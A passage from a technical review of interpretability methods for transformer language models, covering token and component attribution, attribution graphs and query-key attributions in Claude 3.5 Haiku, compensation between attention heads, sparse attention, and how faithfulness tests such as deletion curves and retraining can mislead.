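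AttnLRP does produce signed scores for a chosen output. It belongs to the family of layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output as a number and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, aiming to keep the total constant. In a sum, each term receives relevance in proportion to its size. In a product, such as an attention weight times a value, each factor receives half. To pass relevance through the softmax, AttnLRP uses the function's local slope. For the head above, the slope of the output with respect to the attention score of "film" is

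0.6 · (0.5 − 1.5) = −0.6

where 1.5 is the head's total contribution. More attention to "film" would lower the output, because it would take attention away from "superb". A variant called CP-LRP leaves this step out and treats the attention weights as constants.

The result of backward tracing depends heavily on which output number it starts from. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, and Chen and colleagues found that when AttnLRP starts from a raw logit, it mostly explains this arbitrary offset. They tested whether removing highly scored tokens first lowered the output probability faster than removing them last. This was true for 6% of sentences with raw logits, and for 99% after they subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary.

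### UNPACK

Chen and colleagues propose a method, UNPACK, that follows credit back through individual components as well as tokens. It treats attention heads and MLPs as the same kind of lookup:

output = φ(S) · U

A component turns its scores S into weights φ(S) and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the vectors in U. In an attention head, φ(S) is the attention pattern and U contains the values. In an MLP, φ(S) contains the neurons' activations and U contains the vectors the neurons write. UNPACK keeps these weights fixed at their values from the original run, so the scores and outputs split into sums over the earlier components that wrote to the residual stream.

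The method first measures how much each component adds to the target logit. It divides a head's credit among the positions the head attends to, so the credit of 1.5 in the example becomes 0.3 for "film" and 1.2 for "superb". It then splits each amount equally among the components that built the position's key, those that built its value, and those that built the query at the final position, so each group gets 0.1 of the credit for "film". The process repeats until all the credit reaches the input tokens. The researchers chose the equal split rather than measuring it in the model.

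UNPACK's interaction scores measure how strongly one component affects the scores S of another, so they describe links between parts of the network rather than joint effects of tokens. Chen and colleagues checked the interaction scores by ablation on five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They removed a component's vector from the input of all later attention heads, or of all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Within each layer, the rank correlation between the interaction score and this drop in performance averaged from 0.72 to 0.96. For the largest model, it averaged 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLPs.

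This is good evidence that the scores identify influential components, but the test measures each component's total influence over many texts, not a single link on a single prompt. The researchers also picked five components per layer with widely spaced scores, which makes them easier to rank than components chosen at random.

The second output is a list of paths. Chen and colleagues compared these with a circuit, a group of connected heads, that earlier researchers had identified in GPT-2 by intervening on its activations. When a text mentions two people, such as Alice and Bob, and breaks off just as Bob is handing something over, the circuit supplies the recipient's name, "Alice". Some of its heads suppress the repeated name, "Bob", by changing the queries of other heads that copy a name to the output. UNPACK ranked the suppressing heads first among the inputs to those queries and found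 them every time. Among the inputs to the keys, they ranked tenth and appeared only 48% of the time, so the method correctly linked them to the queries rather than the keys.

However, high credit does not prove that a component is necessary. Components in the first layer received high credit even on control prompts without a repeated name, while the established heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often on those prompts. Telling the two groups apart required a suitable control.

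The third output is a signed score for each token. Chen and colleagues deleted tokens from 300 sentences in order of their scores, once from the highest and once from the lowest, and measured the average gap in output probability between the two orders. The gap was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.084 for information flow routes, 0.066 for AttnLRP and 0.049 for CP-LRP. A random order gave a gap of roughly zero.

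### A comparison on larger models

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested a different set of methods on larger models. The paper's own method, LTP, starts with the direction in the final vector that raises the logit of the correct answer. It finds, layer by layer, which direction at each earlier position would have the same effect, and compares the result with each token's initial vector. In each attention head, half of the signal passes through the values, a quarter through the queries and a quarter through the keys. LTP uses AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax and needs only one forward and one backward pass.

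The comparison also includes *DePass* (2025), which works forwards. It splits the vector at every position into one part per input token and carries these parts through the network, holding the activations fixed. The parts of the final logit sum exactly to that logit.

Jantsch and colleagues replaced either the highest-scoring tokens or all the others with zero vectors. If the scoring method is good, the model should assign the correct answer a low probability in the first case and a high one in the second. The table shows the difference between these probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over different numbers of tokens.

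| Method | Factual statements | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Average attention from the last token | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Information flow routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Simple averages of attention weights did surprisingly well, especially in reading comprehension, where the answer is a short span of the text. Rollout did much worse than these averages, so combining layers in a more elaborate way doesn't necessarily help. LTP's clearest advantage was on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words.

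Jantsch and colleagues report that the methods ranked in the same order on other models, but their results include exceptions. With Llama-2, average attention beat LTP on film reviews by 31.9 to 26.3. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, DePass beat LTP on factual statements by 20.5 to 15.8. The comparison did not include AttnLRP.

Information flow routes scored below a random order on two of the three tasks here, but were nearly the best method in Chen and colleagues' test. The two tests used different models, texts and scoring rules, and Chen and colleagues wrote their own version of the method. Neither paper explains why the results differ, so a method's ranking in one test is weak evidence of how it will do in another.

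### When a feature fires far from its cause

Backward tracing can also start from an internal feature instead of the output. Han, Kim and Kwak did this in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) for CLIP's image encoder, a transformer that divides images into patches. They obtained the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe activations with a few active features at a time.

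People usually interpret such a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. One feature, which the researchers named "Despair", was most active on a patch of background. AttnLRP traced this activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the image, and the feature activated only when a frowning face was also present. Attention had moved information about the pills and the face to the background patch.

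To test the tracing, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and added patches in order of their AttnLRP scores. The feature recovered faster this way than when they added the patches where it had been most active. They also inspected 100 features in each layer by hand. Mismatches between a feature's location and its source were rare in early layers but affected about 14% of the features in layer 22. A later paper, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), describes a feature for the concept "three". Its most active patches seemed arbitrary, but tracing led to three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 in a third.

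Language models mix context across positions, so a feature that fires on a comma may depend on words far from it. Attention weights can therefore be misleading, because a head that attends to the comma may be collecting information about those distant words.

"Despair" also seems to involve a joint effect, but the insertion test does not measure it. Measuring it would require four versions of the image, with only the pills, only the face, both, or neither. The first paper calls its explanations causal. The second uses the term "attributional evidence", which is more accurate for scores that come from tracing rather than intervention.

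### What tracing reveals about joint effects

Methods that hold attention fixed can't measure the interactions that attention creates. In the example with "film" and "superb", if one word is removed, the head puts all its attention on the other. The table compares the head's actual contribution with the contribution predicted from fixed weights.

| Words available to the head | Weights recomputed | Weights held fixed |
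|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "film" | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| "superb" | 3 | 1.2 |
| both | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Interaction | −2 | 0 |

If the attention weights are held fixed, each word always contributes the same amount, so the calculated interaction is always zero. The calculation is exact for the original input, but when "film" is removed, it predicts that the head's contribution falls from 1.5 to 1.2, when it actually rises to 3. Similarly, holding the neurons' activations fixed removes the interactions that arise in MLPs.

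AttnLRP, LTP and UNPACK avoid part of this problem because they also give credit to the tokens that shaped the attention pattern. Jantsch and colleagues measured how much this matters for LTP. On film reviews, its score was 38.3 with the usual balance, but 27.4 when they traced only the content that passes through the network and ignored what determines the attention weights and the MLPs' gates. (These figures come from a separate analysis and are not comparable with the earlier table.)

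These methods still give one score per token. When a contribution needs two factors, the methods split it between them, much as the Shapley value splits an interaction, so the scores don't show that the factors acted together. LTP also leaves out second-order derivatives, which Integrated Hessians uses to measure interactions. Jantsch and colleagues therefore warn that LTP may be less faithful where components interact strongly.

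Comparing prompts can recover some of the missing information. Chen and colleagues traced the logit of the repeated name in sentences like the one about Alice and Bob. The second "Bob" received 7.3% of the positive credit in UNPACK. In control prompts where no name repeats, a name in the same place received 23.9% of the credit for predicting itself. The earlier "Bob" thus seems to reduce the later one's contribution, a joint effect of two distant tokens. Meta-attributions apply the same idea systematically by recomputing one token's score while masking others.

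UNPACK's paths can also suggest where tokens combine. If one path enters a head through its query and another through its key, the two starting tokens may jointly determine where the head attends. But UNPACK scores each path separately, so this interaction remains a hypothesis until someone tests it by masking both tokens or intervening on the head.

Tracing can greatly reduce the computation such tests need. If it narrows a long text to 20 candidate tokens, measuring all 190 of their pairwise interactions takes 211 runs with the rest of the text visible: one with the full text, 20 with one token masked and 190 with two masked. But tracing may give a score near zero to a token that supports the answer in combination with one word and opposes it in combination with another, and so leave that token out of the candidates.

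## Why did an attention head connect two distant tokens?

Tracing with fixed attention can show that a head carried information from "superb" to the final position, but not why the head attended to "superb". The query-key (QK) circuit determines which positions a head attends to, and the output-value (OV) circuit determines what information it moves from them. Explaining a link between distant tokens requires analyzing both circuits, but until recently most tracing methods covered only the OV circuit.

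### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A single neuron in an MLP often responds to many unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore replaced the MLPs with a transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using internal features. Training penalises active features, so only about a hundred are active at each token, out of 30 million in the largest version. In this "cross-layer" transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This design shortens explanations but can skip steps that the model carries out.

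Replacing a transformer's MLPs with the transcoder produces a replacement model. For a small 18-layer transformer, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's errors back in as constants and freeze the attention patterns and rescaling steps at their original values. These corrections force the model's output on that prompt to match the original's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

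With attention frozen, each feature has a linear influence on the features it feeds into. An attribution graph displays these influences. Its nodes are the tokens, active features, errors and possible outputs, and the strength of an edge is

activation of the source feature × its weight to the target feature

If a "Sally" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4 to a "say Sally" feature, the edge between them is 0.8. The edges entering a feature add up to its total input. A graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour.

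Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by ablating features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When they perturbed the original model and the corrected one in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. They therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses to check by intervening on the model.

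### What frozen attention leaves out

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output "Sally". This explains only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, not why it picked that word out of the whole text. The reason must have something to do with "Aunt" coming before it.

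The same gap can make an important token look irrelevant. In one prompt, Haiku is given the "N" and completes the acronym for the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". The graph shows "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each contributing a letter, while "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by affecting where heads attend, which the graph can't show. They call their graphs essentially useless for prompts where the important computation happens in attention.

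Freezing attention is still common because it keeps the calculations manageable. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in an image generator, treats attention as constant and leaves its causes to future work.

### Splitting an attention score into features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap with QK attributions. Their starting point is the attention score before the softmax. The query is the matrix W_Q times the vector x at the attending position, and the key is W_K times the vector y at the attended position, so

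score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) / √d = xᵀ W y / √d, where W = W_Qᵀ W_K

This expression is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in x when y is fixed and linear in y when x is fixed. Kamath and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder at each layer to write the residual stream as a sum of features, a constant bias b and an error:

x = Σ aᵢ fᵢ + b + e

y = Σ cⱼ fⱼ + b + e′

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, and aᵢ and cᵢ are its activations at the two positions. Multiplying out gives one term for every pair of features,

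aᵢ cⱼ · fᵢᵀ W fⱼ / √d

plus similar terms that involve the bias or an error on one or both sides. The sum of all the terms is exactly the attention score, and sorting them by size shows which pairs of features drew the head's attention.

The table gives invented numbers for a head at the second "Aunt" that attends to "Sally".

| Query side, at "Aunt" | Key side, at "Sally" | Term |
|---|---|---|
| "aunt or uncle" feature | "name of an aunt or uncle" feature | 3.0 |
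| "aunt or uncle" feature | "first name" feature | 0.2 |
| bias | "name of an aunt or uncle" feature | 0.3 |
| bias | "first name" feature | 0.5 |
| all other terms, including errors | | 0.0 |
| Attention score | | 4.0 |

The first term, 3, could be the product of the two features' activations, 2 and 1.5, and a weight of 1 between them. It is also an interaction in the sense used for tokens, with zero as the baseline. The score is 4 with both features, 0.8 without the query feature, 0.7 without the key feature, and 0.5 without either, so the interaction is 4 − 0.8 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 3. QK attributions therefore measure joint effects directly, but these are effects of internal features on an attention score, not of tokens on the model's output.

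If each of the other 13 tokens in the text has a score of 0, the softmax gives "Sally" a weight of

e⁴ / (e⁴ + 13) ≈ 0.81

Removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature lowers the score to 0.7 and the weight to about 0.13.

### Which heads carried the information

An attention score matters only if the head then moves something useful. Kamath and colleagues therefore also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge in the attribution graph, which they call its head loading. For a source feature s and a target feature t, the loading of head h is

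aₛ aₜ · (fₜᵀ Oₕ Vₕ fₛ) · attentionₕ

where Vₕ and Oₕ are the head's value and output matrices and attentionₕ is its attention weight between the two positions. The factor in brackets measures how strongly the head turns the source feature into the target feature. If the activations are 2 and 1, the factor is 0.5 and the attention weight is 0.8, the loading is 0.8. A second head with an attention weight of 0.9 but a factor of 0 has a loading of 0, so its attention pattern would tell us nothing about this edge.

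This calculation is hard for transcoder features several layers apart, because information can travel between them through many chains of heads. With five layers of 12 heads each, where a chain can use one head in a layer or skip the layer, there are 13⁵ = 371,293 possible chains, before counting the positions in between. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers, so each part of an edge passes through at most one head.

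They also tried learning features from the outputs of attention layers, and replacing those layers with "multi-token transcoders", whose features move between positions through combinations of heads. Both alternatives built up larger errors across layers. But with the chosen method, influences through the MLPs are no longer linear, so the explanation of an MLP step may hold only for the exact prompt.

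### Cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku

For "Aunt Sally", a small set of heads carried the name to the second "Aunt". Their QK attributions suggested that the heads follow two overlapping rules, attending to any name and attending to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where these heads computed their keys, so the heads could still have copied the name if they had attended to it. Haiku then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally", which is good evidence that these features direct the heads' attention.

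An earlier step must have marked "Sally" as an aunt's name. Kamath and colleagues traced this to other heads, which attended from "Sally" to the "Aunt" just before it. The main interaction was between a "first name" feature on the query side and a "title preceding name" feature on the key side. The model therefore links the distant words in two steps, with earlier heads labeling "Sally" as an aunt's name and a later head detecting that label. The evidence for the first step is weaker because it comes from attributions rather than an intervention.

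Several independent interactions can also make a head attend to the same token. Suppose a text mentions an aunt called Mary Sue and ends with "Aunt Mary". One interaction matches the final "Mary" with a feature on "Sue" for the token after "Mary". Another matches features for names of aunts and uncles on both tokens. Both interactions raise the score for "Sue", and a single attention weight doesn't distinguish them.

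In the second case, Haiku correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended (A is 1776, B is 1945 and C is 1865). The heads responsible for this answer matched "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B with features at the end of the prompt that represent being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The query-side bias also contributed, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. To test this account, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to option A or C, which changed the model's answer.

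That experiment shows how the model finds an option already marked as correct, but not how it decided that 1945 was correct, which is the step where the question and the option have to interact. The graph indicates that features for "end of World War II" in the question contribute to this decision, but error nodes hide the inputs from other positions, and Kamath and colleagues could not trace the mechanism any further.

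In the third case, Haiku has to say whether the color of a banana is yellow. It answers "Yes", or "No" if the prompt has "red" instead. Kamath and colleagues found that two groups of heads compare the color and the fruit directly. They found no clear evidence that the model recalls the color of bananas and compares it with the color in the question. The first group, "concordance heads", attends from the color to "banana" when the two fit, and the second, "discordance heads", does so when they clash. Yellow and banana features raise the attention scores of the first group and lower those of the second, while red and banana features do the opposite. The first group then writes features for plausible properties, and the second writes features for discordant statements.

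Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one to the queries of these heads shifted their attention as predicted and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" by intervening on concordance heads took a stronger intervention than turning "Yes" into "No" by intervening on discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several checks may have to succeed before the model accepts a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

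The same heads seem to check sums. For "18+5=23", they attended from "23" to "5" and matched "5" with a feature for numbers that are five apart. Again there was no clear sign that the model first calculated 23. Masking would show an interaction between "banana" and "yellow" whether the model recalls the color first or compares the two words directly. The intervention on the queries is better evidence for direct comparison, but it doesn't rule out that the model also recalls the color, perhaps in a part of the computation hidden by errors.

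### Competition, position and missing features

QK attributions explain one token's score, but its attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. In the invented example, if one of the other 13 tokens also had a score of 4, the weight on "Sally" would fall from 0.81 to 0.45, even though the QK attributions for "Sally" would stay the same. A term that adds 2 to every token's score may be the largest attribution but have no effect on the weights. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for competing tokens, but still have to inspect them by hand to find the important ones.

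Their formula also covers only positional information in the residual stream. Many models use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their position. If a text mentions two aunts, position may determine which name the model repeats. Kamath and colleagues left this question open.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a method called ACC++. The method first rotates the token vectors so that one matrix describes a head at every position. It then splits the attention score into contributions from earlier heads, MLPs and token embeddings, along directions taken from the head's QK matrix. ACC++ ranks these contributions by their effect on the softmax weight, so a contribution that raises all scores equally gets no credit. It then removes the highest-ranked contributions until the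 weight falls below a threshold.

ACC++ produced much smaller explanations than an earlier version that used a linear approximation to attention. On the task with Alice and Bob, the average circuit in Gemma-2 2B shrank from 7,086 edges to 215. ACC++ doesn't need trained features, but its directions are not always easy to interpret. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each contribution, then tested whether the description fitted strong examples better than random ones. It did for 63% of the contributions in GPT-2 but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

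Errors are a problem for any method based on learned features. In their introduction to replications of attribution graphs by several laboratories, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe the graphs as a way to generate hypotheses. The replications mostly reproduced sensible mechanisms in smaller models, but error nodes often blocked the important paths. A graph also records what happened on one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general.

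### When other heads compensate

To stop Haiku from predicting "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on 3% to 10% of its heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a later head starts attending to it instead. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they were not changing, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer substantially increased the effect of a later one, which can compensate for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation for single heads. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. A small effect from removing one head is therefore weak evidence that the head did nothing.

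*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the other heads already oppose the removed head in the intact model, rather than responding to the damage. If one head adds 0.5 to a logit and causes another to subtract 0.3, removing the first head removes both effects. The logit then falls by only 0.2, even though no other head has taken over. In the task with Alice and Bob, all seven heads that followed the predicted pattern opposed the removed head in this way.

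The result in Haiku doesn't distinguish between a replacement and a counterweight that works through attention, because freezing the other heads' attention would block both. Kamath and colleagues leave a closer study of the effect to future work.

### Testing for a chosen property

Instead of searching through learned features, a researcher can start with a property and ask whether a head uses it. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, pair each query q with two keys. One key k matches the query in the chosen property and the other does not, while everything else stays the same on average. They then calculate

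average of q kᵀ over matching pairs − average of q kᵀ over non-matching pairs

Suppose a single coordinate, either 1 or −1, represents the property. The product of the query and key coordinates is 1 in every matching pair and −1 in every other pair, so the two conditions differ by 2. Properties that do not vary between the conditions cancel out. A standard matrix decomposition then finds the directions in the queries and keys that encode the property, and how many there are.

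Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small attention heads trained on artificial data, where they knew how many dimensions each of two properties had. The method recovered the right numbers as long as the head had enough dimensions for both properties. Swapping the recovered parts between two keys moved all the attention from one item to the other. When the head had too few dimensions, it represented the properties in overlapping directions, and the method no longer counted their dimensions correctly.

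In Llama-3.1-8B, heads that pick out items of a requested category from a list, such as fruits, needed only one direction for each category. Swapping the directions for five categories between two items shifted much of the attention, while swapping five random directions shifted far less. For questions such as which box contains the jam, other heads used both the object's identity and its place in the order of objects. Swapping both moved most of the attention to another box.

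The method can also divide an attention score into parts due to order and identity and an unexplained remainder, so researchers can see how much they have not explained. The random directions provide a control that the Haiku cases mostly lack. But the method finds only properties that researchers think to test, and researchers measured the interventions' effects on attention, not on the model's answers.

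### Do the explanations hold for other texts?

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, try to replace explanations of single prompts with general rules. They study features of individual heads' outputs in GPT-2 and look for three kinds of rule:

- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one item appears anywhere before another, as when a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
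- An absence rule suppresses the feature when a certain item is present, as "Montreal" might do in the same example.
- A counting rule depends on how often an item appears.

About 100 skip-gram rules described most features well enough to separate texts that strongly activated a feature from random texts that did not activate it at all. This is a fairly easy test, and the rules did worse on it in later layers.

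Absence rules, under which a feature activates only if a certain token is absent, are direct evidence that tokens compete for attention in the softmax. One feature activates when "com" follows "://", but if "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. When Friedman and colleagues added copies of such distractors to the start of texts, the corresponding first-layer features became less active with each copy. Looking only at the texts that activate a feature most would miss these rules. It is unclear how common distractors are, since the paper's estimates range from over a quarter of features to a majority.

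*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining one head across a wide range of texts, and uses it to revisit a head from the multiple-choice case. None of the texts that activated the head most were multiple-choice questions. More generally, the head seems to find content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, for example in a dialogue or a classification task. The earlier explanation was right for its prompt but too narrow as a description of the head.

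Another head linked the two tokens of a year such as 1776, the parts of long words, and successive line breaks. Luger and colleagues tested different years and found that the head attended strongly only for those from 1000 to 1986. Neither its attention patterns nor its QK attributions had shown this limit.

A third head attends to items that do not belong. Luger and colleagues tested it on 185 sentences that assign five cities to one country, one of them wrongly. In 98% of the sentences, the head linked the country's name more strongly to the misplaced city than to any other city. This rule was hard to recognise in ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", which has no obvious connection to it. An earlier head had moved information about Zambia to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory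 Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The link was between the charity's name and the distant "Ivory Coast", and neither head's attention pattern alone would have revealed it.

Unlike the case studies of single prompts, these experiments test explanations on new texts. However, HeadVis examines only one pair of positions at a time. It would miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B", because such a rule depends on competition between tokens.

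### Changing the attention layers to make them easier to explain

Some researchers replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a trained substitute for attention layers called Lorsa, which has many simple units, only a few of them active at once. It is meant to separate behaviours that the original model may spread over several heads. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides attribution graphs with such units for the open-weight model Qwen3-1.7B and lists the query and key features that direct each unit's attention. But Lorsa learns new QK circuits, so the features that make it attend to a token may differ from what made the original heads do so.

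Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) instead retrain the model in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They give every possible attention link a gate that either keeps the link or sets it to zero. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping prediction error close to its original level. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links, and its error rose from 3.48 to 3.50. The larger OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its error rose from 2.25 to 2.29.

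For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", it took more than forty heads in the original GPT-2 to account for 80% of the influence of "large" features on the output "small", but only five in the sparse version. Across ten attribution graphs, with a threshold of 90%, it took on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer links between positions in the sparse model. Computing these contributions took minutes per graph instead of hours.

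With only five heads left, Draye and colleagues could examine what directed the heads' attention. Features for quoted words shaped the queries, while features for "opposite" and "large" shaped the keys. They say this agrees with a similar case in Haiku, which gives "grand" as the opposite of the French word "petit". The two cases agree only partly, because the "opposite" features in Haiku shaped the queries. Suppressing those features made Haiku predict synonyms of "petit" instead.

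The sparse model's explanation is easier to check, but it describes a retrained model. The original GPT-2 has a similar prediction error but may attend for different reasons, and its forty heads may do something that the sparse model's five do not. The result is therefore most useful to someone who can deploy the sparse model in place of the original. The GPT-2 experiments also used texts of only 64 tokens, so they provide little evidence about long distances.

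## What do faithfulness tests measure, and when do they mislead?

Nobody has a record of a model's true reasoning to compare an explanation with, so researchers usually test whether removing the highest-scoring tokens changes the output, as it should if those tokens matter. The deletion tests of UNPACK, AttnLRP and LTP worked this way. More recently, *DMDIntel* (2026) replaced the highest-scoring tokens with whitespace and treated the fall in accuracy and confidence as a measure of faithfulness. But the size of that fall depends on more than the quality of the scores.

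### Deletion, prediction and retraining

A deletion curve tracks the output while a researcher removes tokens one by one, starting with the highest-scoring. An insertion curve starts with an empty text and adds tokens in the same order. Two common measures average the changes along such curves:

comprehensiveness = (1/n) Σ [v(full text) − v(text without the k highest-scoring tokens)]

sufficiency = (1/n) Σ [v(full text) − v(text without the k lowest-scoring tokens)]

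Both sums run over k = 1, …, n. Comprehensiveness should be high because removing the top tokens should lower the output, and sufficiency should be low because the output should change little while those tokens remain.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that adds up the contributions of four tokens, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is a general name for these averages. Removing the largest contributions first lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, so comprehensiveness is 0.75. Removing the smallest first lowers it by 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, so sufficiency is 0.5. No other ranking of the tokens scores better on either measure for this model.

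Both measures use only the order of the scores. Scores of 100, 3, 2 and 1 would get the same result as the exact contributions. A good result therefore shows that influential tokens rank near the top, but not that the scores predict the size of any change or identify which tokens interact.

A stricter test asks for numerical predictions. One version is infidelity, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes in a survey of attribution methods. For masks, it amounts to

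infidelity = average of (sum of the removed tokens' scores − observed fall in output)²

where the average covers randomly chosen sets of tokens. The R² used for SPEX measures the same kind of error relative to how much the output varies. One can test interaction scores in this way too, by including them in the predicted fall. A small error is direct evidence of behavioural faithfulness, but only for the kinds of masks in the test.

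Another approach, which Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 under the name ROAR (Remove and Retrain), trains a new model after each removal. Researchers remove the top k% of tokens from every training and test text, train a model on what is left, and calculate

accuracy of the original model on full texts − accuracy of the new model on reduced texts

If this loss is larger than the loss from removing random tokens, the removed tokens held information about the label that the rest of the text could not replace. The new model was trained on text with gaps, so such text is not unusual input for it. But the test provides little evidence about the original model. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, object that ROAR measures a different model, requires a lot of computation and leaks the correct label. The label can leak because the position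 of the gaps depends on an explanation of that label.

### When two passages contain the same answer

Suppose a model can answer a question from either of two passages, A and B, that lie far apart. Its output is 1 if at least one of them is visible and 0 if neither is. Deleting A alone changes nothing, and neither does deleting B alone, so single deletions give both passages a score of 0. The Shapley value of each is 1/2, because a passage adds 1 when revealed first and 0 when revealed second. The interaction is

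1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1

A score of 1 for each passage and −1 for the pair reproduces all four outputs. The negative score means that each passage adds less when the other is present. Neither set of single scores reproduces all four outputs. If the scores are 0 and 0, removing both passages should leave the output unchanged, and if they are 1/2 and 1/2, removing either passage should lower it by 1/2.

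Edin and colleagues use the same function to criticise a test called sensitivity-n, which requires the scores of any n tokens to add up to the effect of removing them together. Removing either passage alone has an effect of 0, so each must score 0. Removing both has an effect of 1, so the same two scores must also sum to 1. Any method that gives each passage a single score therefore fails the test.

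*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) gives the example of a review that calls a film "great, superb and beautiful". Removing any one of the adjectives is unlikely to change the model's prediction. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency partly avoid this problem because they remove several tokens, but redundancy can make them disagree. Suppose an input has three passages, A, B and C. C contributes 0.2 to the output, and A and B contribute a total of 0.8 whether one or both are present.

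| Order of removal | Falls after one, two and three removals | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0, 0.8, 1 | 0.60 |
| C, A, B | 0.2, 0.2, 1 | 0.47 |
| A, C, B | 0, 0.2, 1 | 0.40 |

Comprehensiveness is highest when A and B, the two copies of the answer, both rank above C. Sufficiency, for which lower is better, is measured by removing the lowest-ranked passages first, so it is lowest when B ranks first, C second and A last. No ranking is best on both measures, because the best sufficiency score requires treating one copy as redundant and ranking it below C. Ranking passages by the effect of deleting each one alone puts C first, although it contributes least.

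Retraining doesn't solve this either. If researchers remove A from the data, the new model can learn to use B and keep the same accuracy. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar recalculate the scores after every removal. Once A is gone, deleting B has a large effect, so B rises in the ranking. But in this example, single deletions would still rank C first before anything is removed. The result also describes a series of explanations rather than the one a user sees. Testing for the interaction itself still requires comparing all four combinations of A and B being present or absent.

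### Text unlike anything in training

BERT-style models learn from text with about 15% of the tokens masked, whereas these tests can mask up to 100%. Models that predict the next token usually learn from text without masks. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual altered film-review sentences were for Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google. They counted a sentence as unfamiliar if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the range across three attribution methods that chose which words to alter.

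| Treatment of the chosen words | Unfamiliar to the general instruction-following model | Unfamiliar to a model fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-word token | 97–100% | 1–2% |
| Mask token | 93–99% | 0–1% |
| Attention set to zero | 63–81% | 0% |
| Deletion | 20–81% | 0–2% |
| Rewriting by another language model | 1–11% | 0–2% |

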